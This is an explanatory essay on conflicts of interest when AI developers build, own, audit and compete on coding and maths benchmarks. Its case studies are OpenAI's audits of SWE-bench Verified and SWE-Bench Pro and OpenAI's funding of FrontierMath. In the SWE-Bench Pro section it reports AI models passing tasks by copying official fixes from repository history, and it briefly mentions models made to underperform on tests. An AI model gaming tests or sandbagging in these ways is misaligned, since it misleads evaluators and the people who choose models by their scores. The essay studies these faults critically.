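# Conflicts of interest when an AI developer designs, audits and competes on the same benchmark

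## The five roles a developer can hold in a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be multiple-choice physics questions, software bugs to fix, or mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical studies of benchmarking and found that benchmarks are now central to the release and marketing of new models.

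Benchmarks rank AI models, and the developers that build those models often help to make the benchmarks, pay for them, check them for faults and advertise the results. OpenAI, for instance, has audited two coding benchmarks on which its own models compete, and it paid for and owns most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A developer in several of these roles makes many small decisions that affect its own ranking, though this does not mean that any particular score is wrong.

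### From choosing tasks to retiring them

A benchmark's makers first decide what to measure and collect tasks. The tasks have to be hard enough to separate good models from better ones, and clear enough that a failure means something. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. For each task, the makers write a correct answer or, in programming, a set of automatic tests that a correct solution will pass. This easily goes wrong. For example, if a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, a capable model can fail even though its script is correct.

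The makers also decide which tasks or answers to withhold from developers, so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. This held-out set guards against contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out, in which case its score overstates its ability. Contamination can happen unintentionally because developers train on so much text from the web. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes one official remedy, a program that tests volunteers' models on blind data inside a sealed environment.

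A harness is the software, tools and settings used to run a model on a benchmark. For a multiple-choice question, it is little more than a prompt template, but for a long programming task it assembles the text the model receives at each step, carries out the model's commands, handles errors, and determines when to retry or stop. A score on such a task therefore depends on both the model and the harness, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues.

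A program may score the answers by comparing answer letters or running tests, or a second AI model may judge them. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created FrontierMath, reports in its guide *Why benchmarking is hard* that the choice of judge can noticeably change the result.

After a benchmark is published, users report wrong answers in it and the makers issue a corrected version. Scores on the old and new versions are not comparable, so *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends version control. Eventually the benchmark saturates, meaning the leading models all score near the top and it no longer distinguishes them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) advises makers to write the rules for revision and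 retirement at the design stage. Without such rules, the maintainer decides when to retire the benchmark after seeing which models are ahead.

### Who decides what

A developer can hold five roles in a benchmark. The designer makes the benchmark or pays for it. The owner controls the tasks and answers. The auditor checks whether the benchmark's tasks, answers and tests are sound. (This differs from a company audit, in which outsiders check a developer's safety claims and practices.) The competitor has a model in the ranking, and the promoter advertises the scores or recommends the benchmark. A developer that launches a model with a chart of its scores is both a competitor and a promoter.

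A designer's discretion lies mostly in choosing the tasks. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give every task a weight and show that a firm with influence over the design gains by raising the weights on tasks that suit its models. Including or excluding a task is the special case in which the weight is one or zero. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) notes that designers may favour particular kinds of model "intentionally or not". Anthropic's guide, for example, tells teams to look for their first tasks in their bug tracker and support queue, which is sensible for internal testing. But a developer that built a public benchmark this way would fill it with the work its own customers do, which is probably the work it has tuned its models for most. A designer can also put itself at a disadvantage by keeping only the tasks its latest model fails.

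A developer that owns a benchmark can see the answers, and can benefit from this even if it keeps a promise not to train on them. Engineers who have read the problems know the topics, the length of the solutions and the form of the answers, and they can hardly forget this when they choose training data. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe training examples that closely resemble a benchmark's tasks without copying them and have effects similar to memorisation.

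Evaluators with no model to sell make a related mistake when they report results from the same tasks they used to tune prompts and settings. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body set up by nine countries and the European Union, ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. The Network tells evaluators to tune on one part of the tasks, typically 70–80%, and to report results only from a separate part that they have not looked at while tuning. A competitor that owns the whole benchmark has no unseen part unless it lets someone else hold one.

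Good practice and self-interest are hardest to distinguish in auditing. An auditor with limited time starts with the tasks that strong models fail. This is reasonable because, according to Anthropic's guide, a task that a leading model fails in every one of many trials is usually broken. But suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks. A's developer examines the 40 tasks that A failed and removes eight that are faulty. B had passed five of those eight, perhaps by correctly guessing an unstated requirement. A now scores 60 out of 92, or 65%, and B scores 55 out of 92, or 60%. Every removal was correct, but together they turned a tie into a five-point lead for A. Nobody checked the 60 tasks that A passed, where some tests may have been too lax to catch a bad solution and some requirements may have unfairly caused B to fail.

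The same is true of timing. A developer may start to doubt a benchmark in the month it loses the lead on it, simply because that is when its staff first read the failures closely.

Competitors choose settings, including the harness, and these greatly affect scores on long tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite scores for six leading models on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, that ranged from 41.0% to 45.9% under one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5, the highest scorer, reached 55.4% under Claude Code, its own developer's harness. That gain was about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5 by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. A developer's engineers know their own model best and will naturally find the settings that suit it, while a rival's model gets the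 defaults.

How much room this leaves depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different harnesses rank the same models. Its reliability estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark of web tasks to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide uncertainty, especially around the lower figure. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models doing AI research tasks kept the same order under all three harness settings. Simple question-and-answer tests leave still less room. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread it could not distinguish from chance. Developers' reported scores on that benchmark matched those from independent runs.

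Finally, the promoter chooses which accurate results to publicize. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and that attempts are independent. If three attempts are allowed and one success is enough, the expected score is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If all three attempts must succeed, it is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic's guide recommends the lenient measure for tools where one success is enough and the strict one where customers need consistency, so a promoter can defend either. The promoter can also choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models are tested on twenty benchmarks, each will lead on roughly ten by chance, and each developer can fill a launch chart with the ten where its model led.

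### A position, not a motive

Medicine has the most developed vocabulary for this problem. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest might be the patient's welfare and the secondary one a fee from a drug company. In benchmarking, the primary interest is an accurate comparison of models, and the secondary interest is the developer's wish to sell one of them. That wish is not improper, but it becomes a problem if it influences a decision such as whether a test question is ambiguous.

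Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on it. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the second chapter of the National Academies' report, gives reasons not to rely on a professional's assurance that money would never sway them. Outsiders usually cannot establish motives, and seriously trying to would be slow and intrusive. The professional may not know either, since social science research suggests that people can be influenced without being aware of it.

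A better objection is that people should judge the decision itself and ignore the decision-maker's finances. The chapter replies that most of those affected lack the knowledge to judge it, that experts may be able to do so only after the harm is done, and that many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side. The last point applies well to benchmarks, but the first applies less well when tasks and logs are public, because rival developers have the expertise and a strong incentive to check them.

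The Institute of Medicine said that the likelihood of undue influence depends on the value of the secondary interest, its duration and depth, and how much discretion the person has. It also conceded that the evidence was limited and mostly observational, and that some prominent physicians thought the concern was out of proportion to the proven harm. An observer can use the definition to identify where bias could enter, but needs evidence to determine how much does.

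Errors, contamination and fraud are easy to confuse with a conflict of interest. A benchmark maker with no stake in the results can still make an error, such as a wrong entry in the answer key. Contamination occurs when benchmark material ends up in a model's training data, and a public benchmark can contaminate every developer's models at once. Fraud requires an intention to deceive. A conflict of interest can exist without any of these problems, though it affects who looks for errors and how hard they look.

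Esposito and Zhang's model of a score helps to show why that matters. In simplified form it reads

score = quality + bias + noise,

where quality is the model's true ability, bias is any predictable gap between ability and score, and noise is random. Repeated runs and more tasks reduce the noise. They do nothing about a bias that arises because a long series of close calls, each reasonable, leaned the same way.

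### What hangs on the scores

The secondary interest is large. Branford and Kraft point out that benchmarks are important for marketing because buyers use scores to decide which model to deploy. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to obtain a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Esposito and Zhang add that whoever decides what a benchmark measures and when to retire it shapes the account of AI progress on which investors and regulators rely. Laboratories at the top of a ranking gain citations and prestige, so other researchers build systems that can compete on the same tasks, and fewer take up work that no prominent benchmark rewards. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks also play a part in classifying which general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

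Scores also affect whether a developer releases a model. Several developers have published safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities would oblige them to add safeguards or hold a model back, and they use test results as part of the evidence of whether a model has them. Here a developer has a commercial interest in low scores, because a high score for skill at cyberattacks, for example, can delay a launch. Eriksson and colleagues note research in which models were deliberately made to underperform on tests, but a developer can also get a low score just by stopping work on its prompts early. The International Network warns that weak efforts to draw out a model's abilities lead evaluators to underestimate them.

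The table sets each role beside that of competitor.

| Role | What its holder decides | Main conflict when the holder also competes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | Which tasks to include, and what counts as success | Picks tasks that suit its own models |
| Owner | Who sees the tasks and answers | Prepares its models with knowledge that rivals lack |
| Auditor | Which tasks to doubt, and when | Looks for faults where its own models fail |
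| Competitor | Harness, settings and number of attempts | Tunes the conditions for its own model and leaves rivals on defaults |
| Promoter | Which scores and benchmarks to publicise | Reports the comparisons that it wins |

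## OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks on which it competes

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and it soon became standard in announcements of new AI models. In February 2026 OpenAI advised the industry to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It withdrew that advice in July 2026, one day before releasing a model that trailed its main rival on SWE-Bench Pro by 15 points. OpenAI supported each decision with an audit that found real faults in the benchmark, and each time a competitor held the top score.

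### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

Academic researchers created the original SWE-bench in 2023. They took its problems from GitHub, the website where programmers develop much of the world's open-source software. Each problem is based on an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request, and a code change that resolved it and was accepted by the project's maintainers. The model is given the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the change, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. To count as correct, the fix must pass every test. Some of the tests failed on the old code, while the others passed on it and check whether the fix has broken anything else. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 2,294 problems from 12 projects, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

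Making a benchmark this way takes little work, because programmers have already written the problems, the solutions and the tests. But they wrote the tests to check their own solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user points out that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a warning in the exact words that the project's developers agreed on in a later discussion. A model without access to that discussion has almost no chance of passing.

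OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, but unfair problems made its models look weaker than they were. It therefore recruited 93 Python developers to check a random sample of 1,699 problems. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a problem was excluded if any reviewer found a serious fault, and 68.3% were. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team then chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the hardest as they could.

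GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Some of that rise might have come from an easier mix of problems, so OpenAI compared scores within each difficulty level, and they rose there too. It also published the reviewers' instructions and all their ratings, so anyone could dispute the exclusion of a particular problem. In the same post, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably already seen some of the problems.

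### The February 2026 audit

Eighteen months later, the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That was slow progress by the standards of the field. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

OpenAI first ran o3, one of its older models, on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 problems that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that the problem description didn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining seven had various other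 faults.

One of the 49 comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make its diagram-drawing component read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails with an import error before any test checks what the code does. An example of the extra features comes from SymPy, an algebra library, where a single change fixed three separate bugs in one function. The benchmark's description covers only one of these bugs but its tests cover all three, so models often fix the described bug and fail on the others.

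OpenAI next found that its own newest model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in version 4.1. The model's training data evidently included the release notes.

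To see whether this went further, OpenAI had GPT-5 question the chat version of its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each of the 500 problems, GPT-5 had the identifier, the description, the original human fix and the tests. Over 15 turns, it tried to get the other model to reveal details of the problem that the model had not been given. GPT-5 could reword its instructions and questions, and it could write the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, specific information the other model had revealed, from none to strong. For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself, and OpenAI's staff then read the cases that the company published.

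All three models had been trained on at least some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a problem in Django's login code when given one line of a description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to Astropy, an astronomy library, along with the programmer's comment above it, word for word. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the corrected pattern for checking usernames when given only a problem's identifier.

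These examples show that models from all three developers were contaminated, but they give little indication of the extent. OpenAI printed one example for each model and gave no counts, so a reader cannot tell whether GPT-5 extracted answers to ten problems or three hundred, or whether one developer's model had memorized more than another's. OpenAI also acknowledged that the three models probably differed in general ability, which would make such a comparison harder to interpret.

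OpenAI concluded that rising scores on Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It had stopped reporting Verified scores, and it asked other developers to do the same and to report SWE-Bench Pro scores for the time being. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that the public part of Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while Verified has 500 in Python alone. OpenAI's contamination probe found fewer and milder cases on Pro than on Verified, with no complete fix recited from memory. OpenAI acknowledged that Pro was "not perfect", but it reported no review of Pro's tests like the one it had just done on Verified's.

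### A ceiling that models went through

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of Verified. If no model could solve any of them, and every other problem was sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best model scored 80.9%, only 13 or 14 problems short. Under those assumptions, models had little room left to improve on the benchmark, and retiring it made sense regardless of which developer led.

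But 83.6% was never a hard ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems considered nearly impossible, which make up 6.2% of the benchmark, more than twice the gap between the best score and that supposed limit. A model may pass a faulty test because it remembers the original fix or because it guesses well. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and OpenAI granted that some models might guess it. The reviewers may also have judged some problems too harshly. For `edit_only` the evidence points to memory, but OpenAI did not publish the reasoning behind the other 30 solutions.

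The ceiling looked even weaker four months later. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected partners, scored 95.5% on Verified. That score means it solved about 478 problems, and since only 418 lie outside the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty, it must have solved at least about 60 of the 82. If it recalled the solutions from memory, OpenAI was right and the last dozen points on Verified measure exposure to the answers. If it instead studied each project's habits and inferred what the maintainers would want, many of those problems were hard in an unusual way but still solvable. These explanations lead to opposite views of the benchmark's retirement, and testing them would start with the list of the 82 problems.

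### What a sample of failures leaves out

The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that o3 had trouble solving. OpenAI's engineers did not review the other 362 problems in the benchmark.

Sampling failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones. Cognition, which makes coding agents and a benchmark of its own, counts both errors as misclassifications. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* cites experiments by the evaluator METR in which high-scoring models often wrote patches that human maintainers would not have accepted, and an audit of failures would miss nearly all such cases.

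The method would also miss some of the faults it was designed to catch. If o3 had memorised the Pylint fix, it would have named its function `get_annotation` and passed in all 64 runs, and the problem would have looked sound. The contamination that OpenAI found in the second half of its work could therefore have caused the first half to miss unfair tests.

When a developer audits its own model's failures, correctly removing faulty tasks can break a tie, as in the earlier example, or even reverse a ranking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model A solves 70 of 100 tasks and model B solves 75. A's developer audits A's 30 failures and removes 15 tasks that really are faulty, six of which B had solved. A now leads, with 70 of the remaining 85 tasks solved (82.4%) to B's 69 (81.2%).

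If someone then audits B's failures as well and finds that six of the tasks A solved and B failed are also faulty, removing those six leaves 79 tasks. A has solved 64 of them (81.0%) and B has solved 69 (87.3%), so B leads again, by slightly more than before. The bias arose entirely because the first auditor checked only A's failures, and checking those 30 tasks more carefully would not have revealed it.

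OpenAI's February audit was milder than this example because it removed no tasks and recalculated no scores. OpenAI also chose the sample using o3, which was no longer competing for the lead, and the problems o3 failed were probably hard for other developers' models of the same period too. OpenAI's commercial interest could more easily have influenced its larger decisions about when to abandon Verified and what to recommend in its place.

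### Early warnings about SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026 within a day of the recommendation, agreed that Verified was flawed but begged readers not to switch to Pro. The post was based on a review of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with help from Claude and published in full. Many tests barely checked the feature in question. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let users register with an invitation and no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. In another project, flipt, the programmers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and later corrected it. Pro's tests predate the correction, so a model that does what the task asks will fail.

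A random sample favours no developer and can reveal faults in tasks that models pass as well as in those they fail. But a sample of 100 tasks gives an imprecise estimate, and this audit depended on one person and one AI model. A commenter on the post later said they had audited all of Pro and judged 15–24% of it unsolvable. The commenter had raised the matter in the benchmark's public repository and got no answer.

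In May 2026 Datacurve, a start-up, introduced a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, and published figures from its own audit of Pro. It reported 8% false positives, where the tests accept a wrong solution, and 25% false negatives, where they reject a correct one. Datacurve had an obvious interest in finding fault with Pro, and like Scale AI it does business with AI developers. Still, its false-negative figure is close to the commenter's estimate of unsolvable tasks.

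Datacurve's audit also found that Claude models had passed some tasks by looking up the answer, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Pro runs each task inside a container, a sealed copy of the project's files, and the containers held the project's entire history of changes, including the official fix. An agent that searched the history could copy the fix and pass the tests. CAIS had found the same problem in its own runs. It hid the old history until scoring and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the answers. This is a fault more in how people ran the benchmark than in the tasks, and evaluators can avoid it. When Epoch AI runs the older benchmark, it deletes all history later than the issue and allows no network access, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

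### The July 2026 audit

OpenAI published its own review, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July. An automatic filter checked all 731 public tasks, using each task's instructions, its tests and a record of models' attempts, and flagged 286 as suspect. OpenAI then carried out two parallel reviews of those 286.

In one review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding product, investigated each task. They could open the project's files, run the tests and study how models had failed. This helped them judge whether a competent programmer could fill any gaps in the task's description by reading the surrounding code. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

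In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task, judging it from the description, the tests and the official solution before reading the filter's analysis. They classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation of Pro. It named no successor and called for new, purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced developers.

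The faults fell into four groups. Two had also appeared in February: tests that demanded unstated details, and descriptions that omitted something the tests required. The others were misleading descriptions and tests that checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task from the OpenLibrary project whose description calls for one space where the hidden test expects two. The agents and the engineers agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that checked too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

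The July method was an important improvement on February's because the filter covered every task and looked for lax tests as well as strict ones, so OpenAI could find faults that had helped models as well as faults that had hurt them. But the engineers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit does not show how many of the other 445 are broken. OpenAI also did not report mixing any sound tasks in with the flagged ones, which would have shown how often the engineers wrongly judged a sound task to be broken. It did not say whose models had made the attempts that the filter read. If they were mainly OpenAI's, the search would have leaned towards tasks that OpenAI's models had failed.

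OpenAI says that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 flagged tasks, yet they classed only 249 as broken. OpenAI does not explain the other 37, which may have fallen below some threshold of severity.

The best score on Pro at the time was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, which is higher than the audit's findings seem to allow. The maximum would be 72.6% if all 200 broken tasks were unsolvable, but some of them had lax tests, which make passing easier. Treating only the rest as unsolvable gives a maximum of about 77% on the agents' figures and 75% on the engineers'. The leading model had therefore passed at least 26 tasks, or at least 36 on the engineers' count, whose tests or descriptions should have made a competent solution fail, according to the audit. It may have guessed, memorized or copied the answers, or the tasks may have been less broken than the reviewers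 thought.

### Who was ahead each time

OpenAI's February post does not name the model behind the 80.9% on Verified, but the figure matches the one Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 80.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about a point behind the leader. On Pro, the developers' own figures, as listed in AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro*, put OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex at 56.4%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 52%. OpenAI thus advised the industry to move from Verified, where it was slightly behind, to Pro, where it was slightly ahead.

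That lead depended on the harness. When CAIS ran the next generation of models through one plain harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. This reversed the order of the reported scores: OpenAI had reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, and Claude's reported score was 53.4%. But according to Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a commercial comparison page, GPT-5.4 led by 4.1 points on Scale AI's own ranking, which also uses a common harness. With margins this small, nobody could say with confidence which developer was ahead on Pro in the spring of 2026.

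By July there was no such doubt. OpenAI again quoted a score, 80.3%, without naming the model, which was Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, the generally available version, scored 80%. Some launch coverage, including The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gave the higher figure to Fable 5, but Anthropic's system card assigns it to Mythos 5. On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.6%. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported the audit and the release together. Willison's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a post still marked as a draft, observed that Fable 5's large lead on Pro might help explain why OpenAI had published its criticism the day before.

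The suspicion is reasonable, but several facts count against it. OpenAI had helped to create Verified, and in February it announced that its own three-reviewer check had let dozens of bad problems through. It described contamination in its own model before discussing other developers' models. In July it had to admit that its advice of less than five months earlier was wrong. It also published the unfavourable comparison in its launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which shows 64.6% for Sol in the same row as 80% for Fable 5. Outsiders with no competing model had reported serious faults in Pro months before.

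Those early reports can also support the opposite conclusion. The LessWrong post appeared in February, when OpenAI was ahead on Pro by its own figures, and OpenAI published its review of Pro's tests in July, when it was far behind. But the delay could be innocent, because no model had come near 80% in February, and a score that high is a good reason to investigate a benchmark when people suspect that a quarter of its tasks are unsolvable.

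Anthropic was in the opposite position, since it led on both Verified and Pro. Its June system card reported its scores on both without mentioning OpenAI's criticism of Verified or the outside audits of Pro. The card described Pro as having "reduced public ground-truth leakage", weeks after Datacurve had reported that Claude models were finding the answers in the containers. A developer that keeps using a benchmark on which it scores well has the same conflict of interest as one that drops a benchmark on which it scores poorly, but it attracts less attention because it publishes nothing new.

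### Artificial Analysis drops Pro

The best evidence that dropping Pro was justified comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models but does not build them. In May 2026 it launched an index of coding agents that combined three benchmarks, including a version of Pro. In June it replaced Pro with DeepSWE, according to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The Decoder reports that the firm made the change in the middle of the month, about three weeks before OpenAI's audit, because some models had copied solutions from the project's history.

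Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. The benchmark's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no official fix for a model to look up or reproduce from its training data. They also wrote the scoring programs by hand to check the code's behavior rather than its structure.

The change raised GPT-5.5's score in OpenAI's Codex from 65 points to 76, although the model itself had not changed. GPT-5.5 overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Fable 5 came first with 77. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Artificial Analysis's version of Pro. If the three benchmarks counted equally, as they do in the current version of the index, the 11-point rise means that GPT-5.5 scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on the test it replaced.

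OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.6 gives results on both benchmarks and shows the same pattern.

| Model | Developer | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 64.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 59.4% | 67.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 80.0% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 69.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 54.2% | 11.8% |

Both Claude models score about ten points lower on DeepSWE than on Pro, and both OpenAI models score about eight points higher. The Claude models may have scored higher on Pro because they benefited from answers in its containers or in their training data that DeepSWE lacks. Pro's tests may also have rejected many correct solutions from OpenAI's models that fairer tests would accept, or DeepSWE's longer tasks may suit those models better. The table does not show which of these causes account for the differences.

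The choice of benchmark affects which model ranks higher. Fable 5 leads Sol by 15.4 points on Pro but trails it by three on DeepSWE. OpenAI took advantage of this difference in its GPT-5.6 announcement, which advertised Sol's 80 points on the revised coding index that included DeepSWE, 2.8 ahead of Fable 5, and called the index independent. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol comes close second to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports the same lead and says that the firm supported OpenAI with evaluation before the release. Artificial Analysis soon replaced DeepSWE too, switching to Cognition's FrontierCode in October.

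### What outsiders would need to repeat the audits

Neither Scale AI nor the SWE-bench authors appear to have responded publicly to OpenAI's audits. The SWE-bench website still has instructions for running Verified and a request that researchers who use it cite the original paper. Scale AI would have had trouble contesting particular findings anyway, because OpenAI did not say which tasks it had judged broken.

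OpenAI disclosed less than it had in 2024, when it released the ratings for every problem its reviewers had examined. The February post identifies only six of the 138 problems and omits the engineers' verdicts and o3's 64 sets of results. It describes the contamination probe but leaves out the full transcripts and the results for each model. The July post omits the lists of 286, 200 and 249 tasks, the individual labels, the agents' instructions and the names of the models whose attempts the filter processed. Withholding some of this could be justified, because a published list of faults would show developers which odd details the hidden tests require, and a future model might learn them in training. That reason is weak for benchmarks whose tasks and tests are already public, and weaker still for ones that OpenAI was telling people to stop using.

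Anyone with the list of tasks judged broken and the two models' results for each task could answer in a few minutes the question most readers had in July, which was whether Fable 5 would still lead Sol with those tasks removed. On Pro's 731 tasks, Fable 5's score of 80% means it passed about 113 more than Sol, which scored 64.6%. Without the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents and researcher judged broken, Sol would draw level only if Fable 5 had passed about 113 more of those 200 than Sol had. That imbalance would be extraordinary, but it can't be ruled out given the reports of copied answers.

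## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for and largely owned by a competitor

OpenAI, whose models compete for the top score on FrontierMath, paid Epoch AI to produce the core of the benchmark. Nearly all of the problems are secret, and OpenAI is the only developer with access to most of the answers. By contrast, anyone can download the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and look for the faults that OpenAI described.

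### What OpenAI paid for

Mathematicians wrote 350 original problems for the first version of FrontierMath. The 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 50 in Tier 4 are research mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch published 12 problems as samples and scores models on the remaining 290 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 in Tier 4.

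A model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a single whole number. It gets one point if the answer matches the official one and nothing otherwise. This makes grading quick, but a model could also earn the point by having memorized one number.

Problems like these are expensive to produce. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and Epoch then approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has all the problem statements, and all the solutions except those to a held-out set of 50 problems. Epoch can test any developer's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It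 also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

OpenAI was an owner of FrontierMath and a competitor on it. As the paying client, it was also a designer, although Epoch describes its contribution only as money and technical expertise. The contract did not let OpenAI block a bad score for its own model or a good score for a rival's.

### The dispute over disclosure

Epoch released the FrontierMath paper on 7 November 2024 with no mention of OpenAI. It had already asked OpenAI for permission to name it as the sponsor, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing o3, a new reasoning model, on 20 December. At that announcement, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said every model on the market scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 could get "over 25%", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

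On the same day, Epoch announced the partnership and added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support. It did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions. Epoch disclosed this in January 2025, after critics complained publicly that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. The critics had four complaints, some better supported than others.

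The complaint about late disclosure is justified. For six weeks, readers of the paper could not have known that a competitor had paid for the benchmark. For about another month, they knew about the funding but not about OpenAI's access to the benchmark, which mattered more for judging o3's score. OpenAI was responsible for much of the first delay, because Epoch AI needed its permission to disclose the funding and OpenAI gave it only when it had a record to announce. But Epoch AI had agreed to that condition, and it acknowledges that it left out the access and ownership terms in December.

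Epoch was more clearly at fault for what it failed to tell its contributors. Its contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it told only some of them, not systematically, and did not name the company. It had also asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and to keep the problems off shared online editors to prevent leaks. A mathematician who followed those rules could reasonably assume that no AI developer would see the problems. Some contributors might have refused to take part or asked for more money if they had known that OpenAI would get their solutions.

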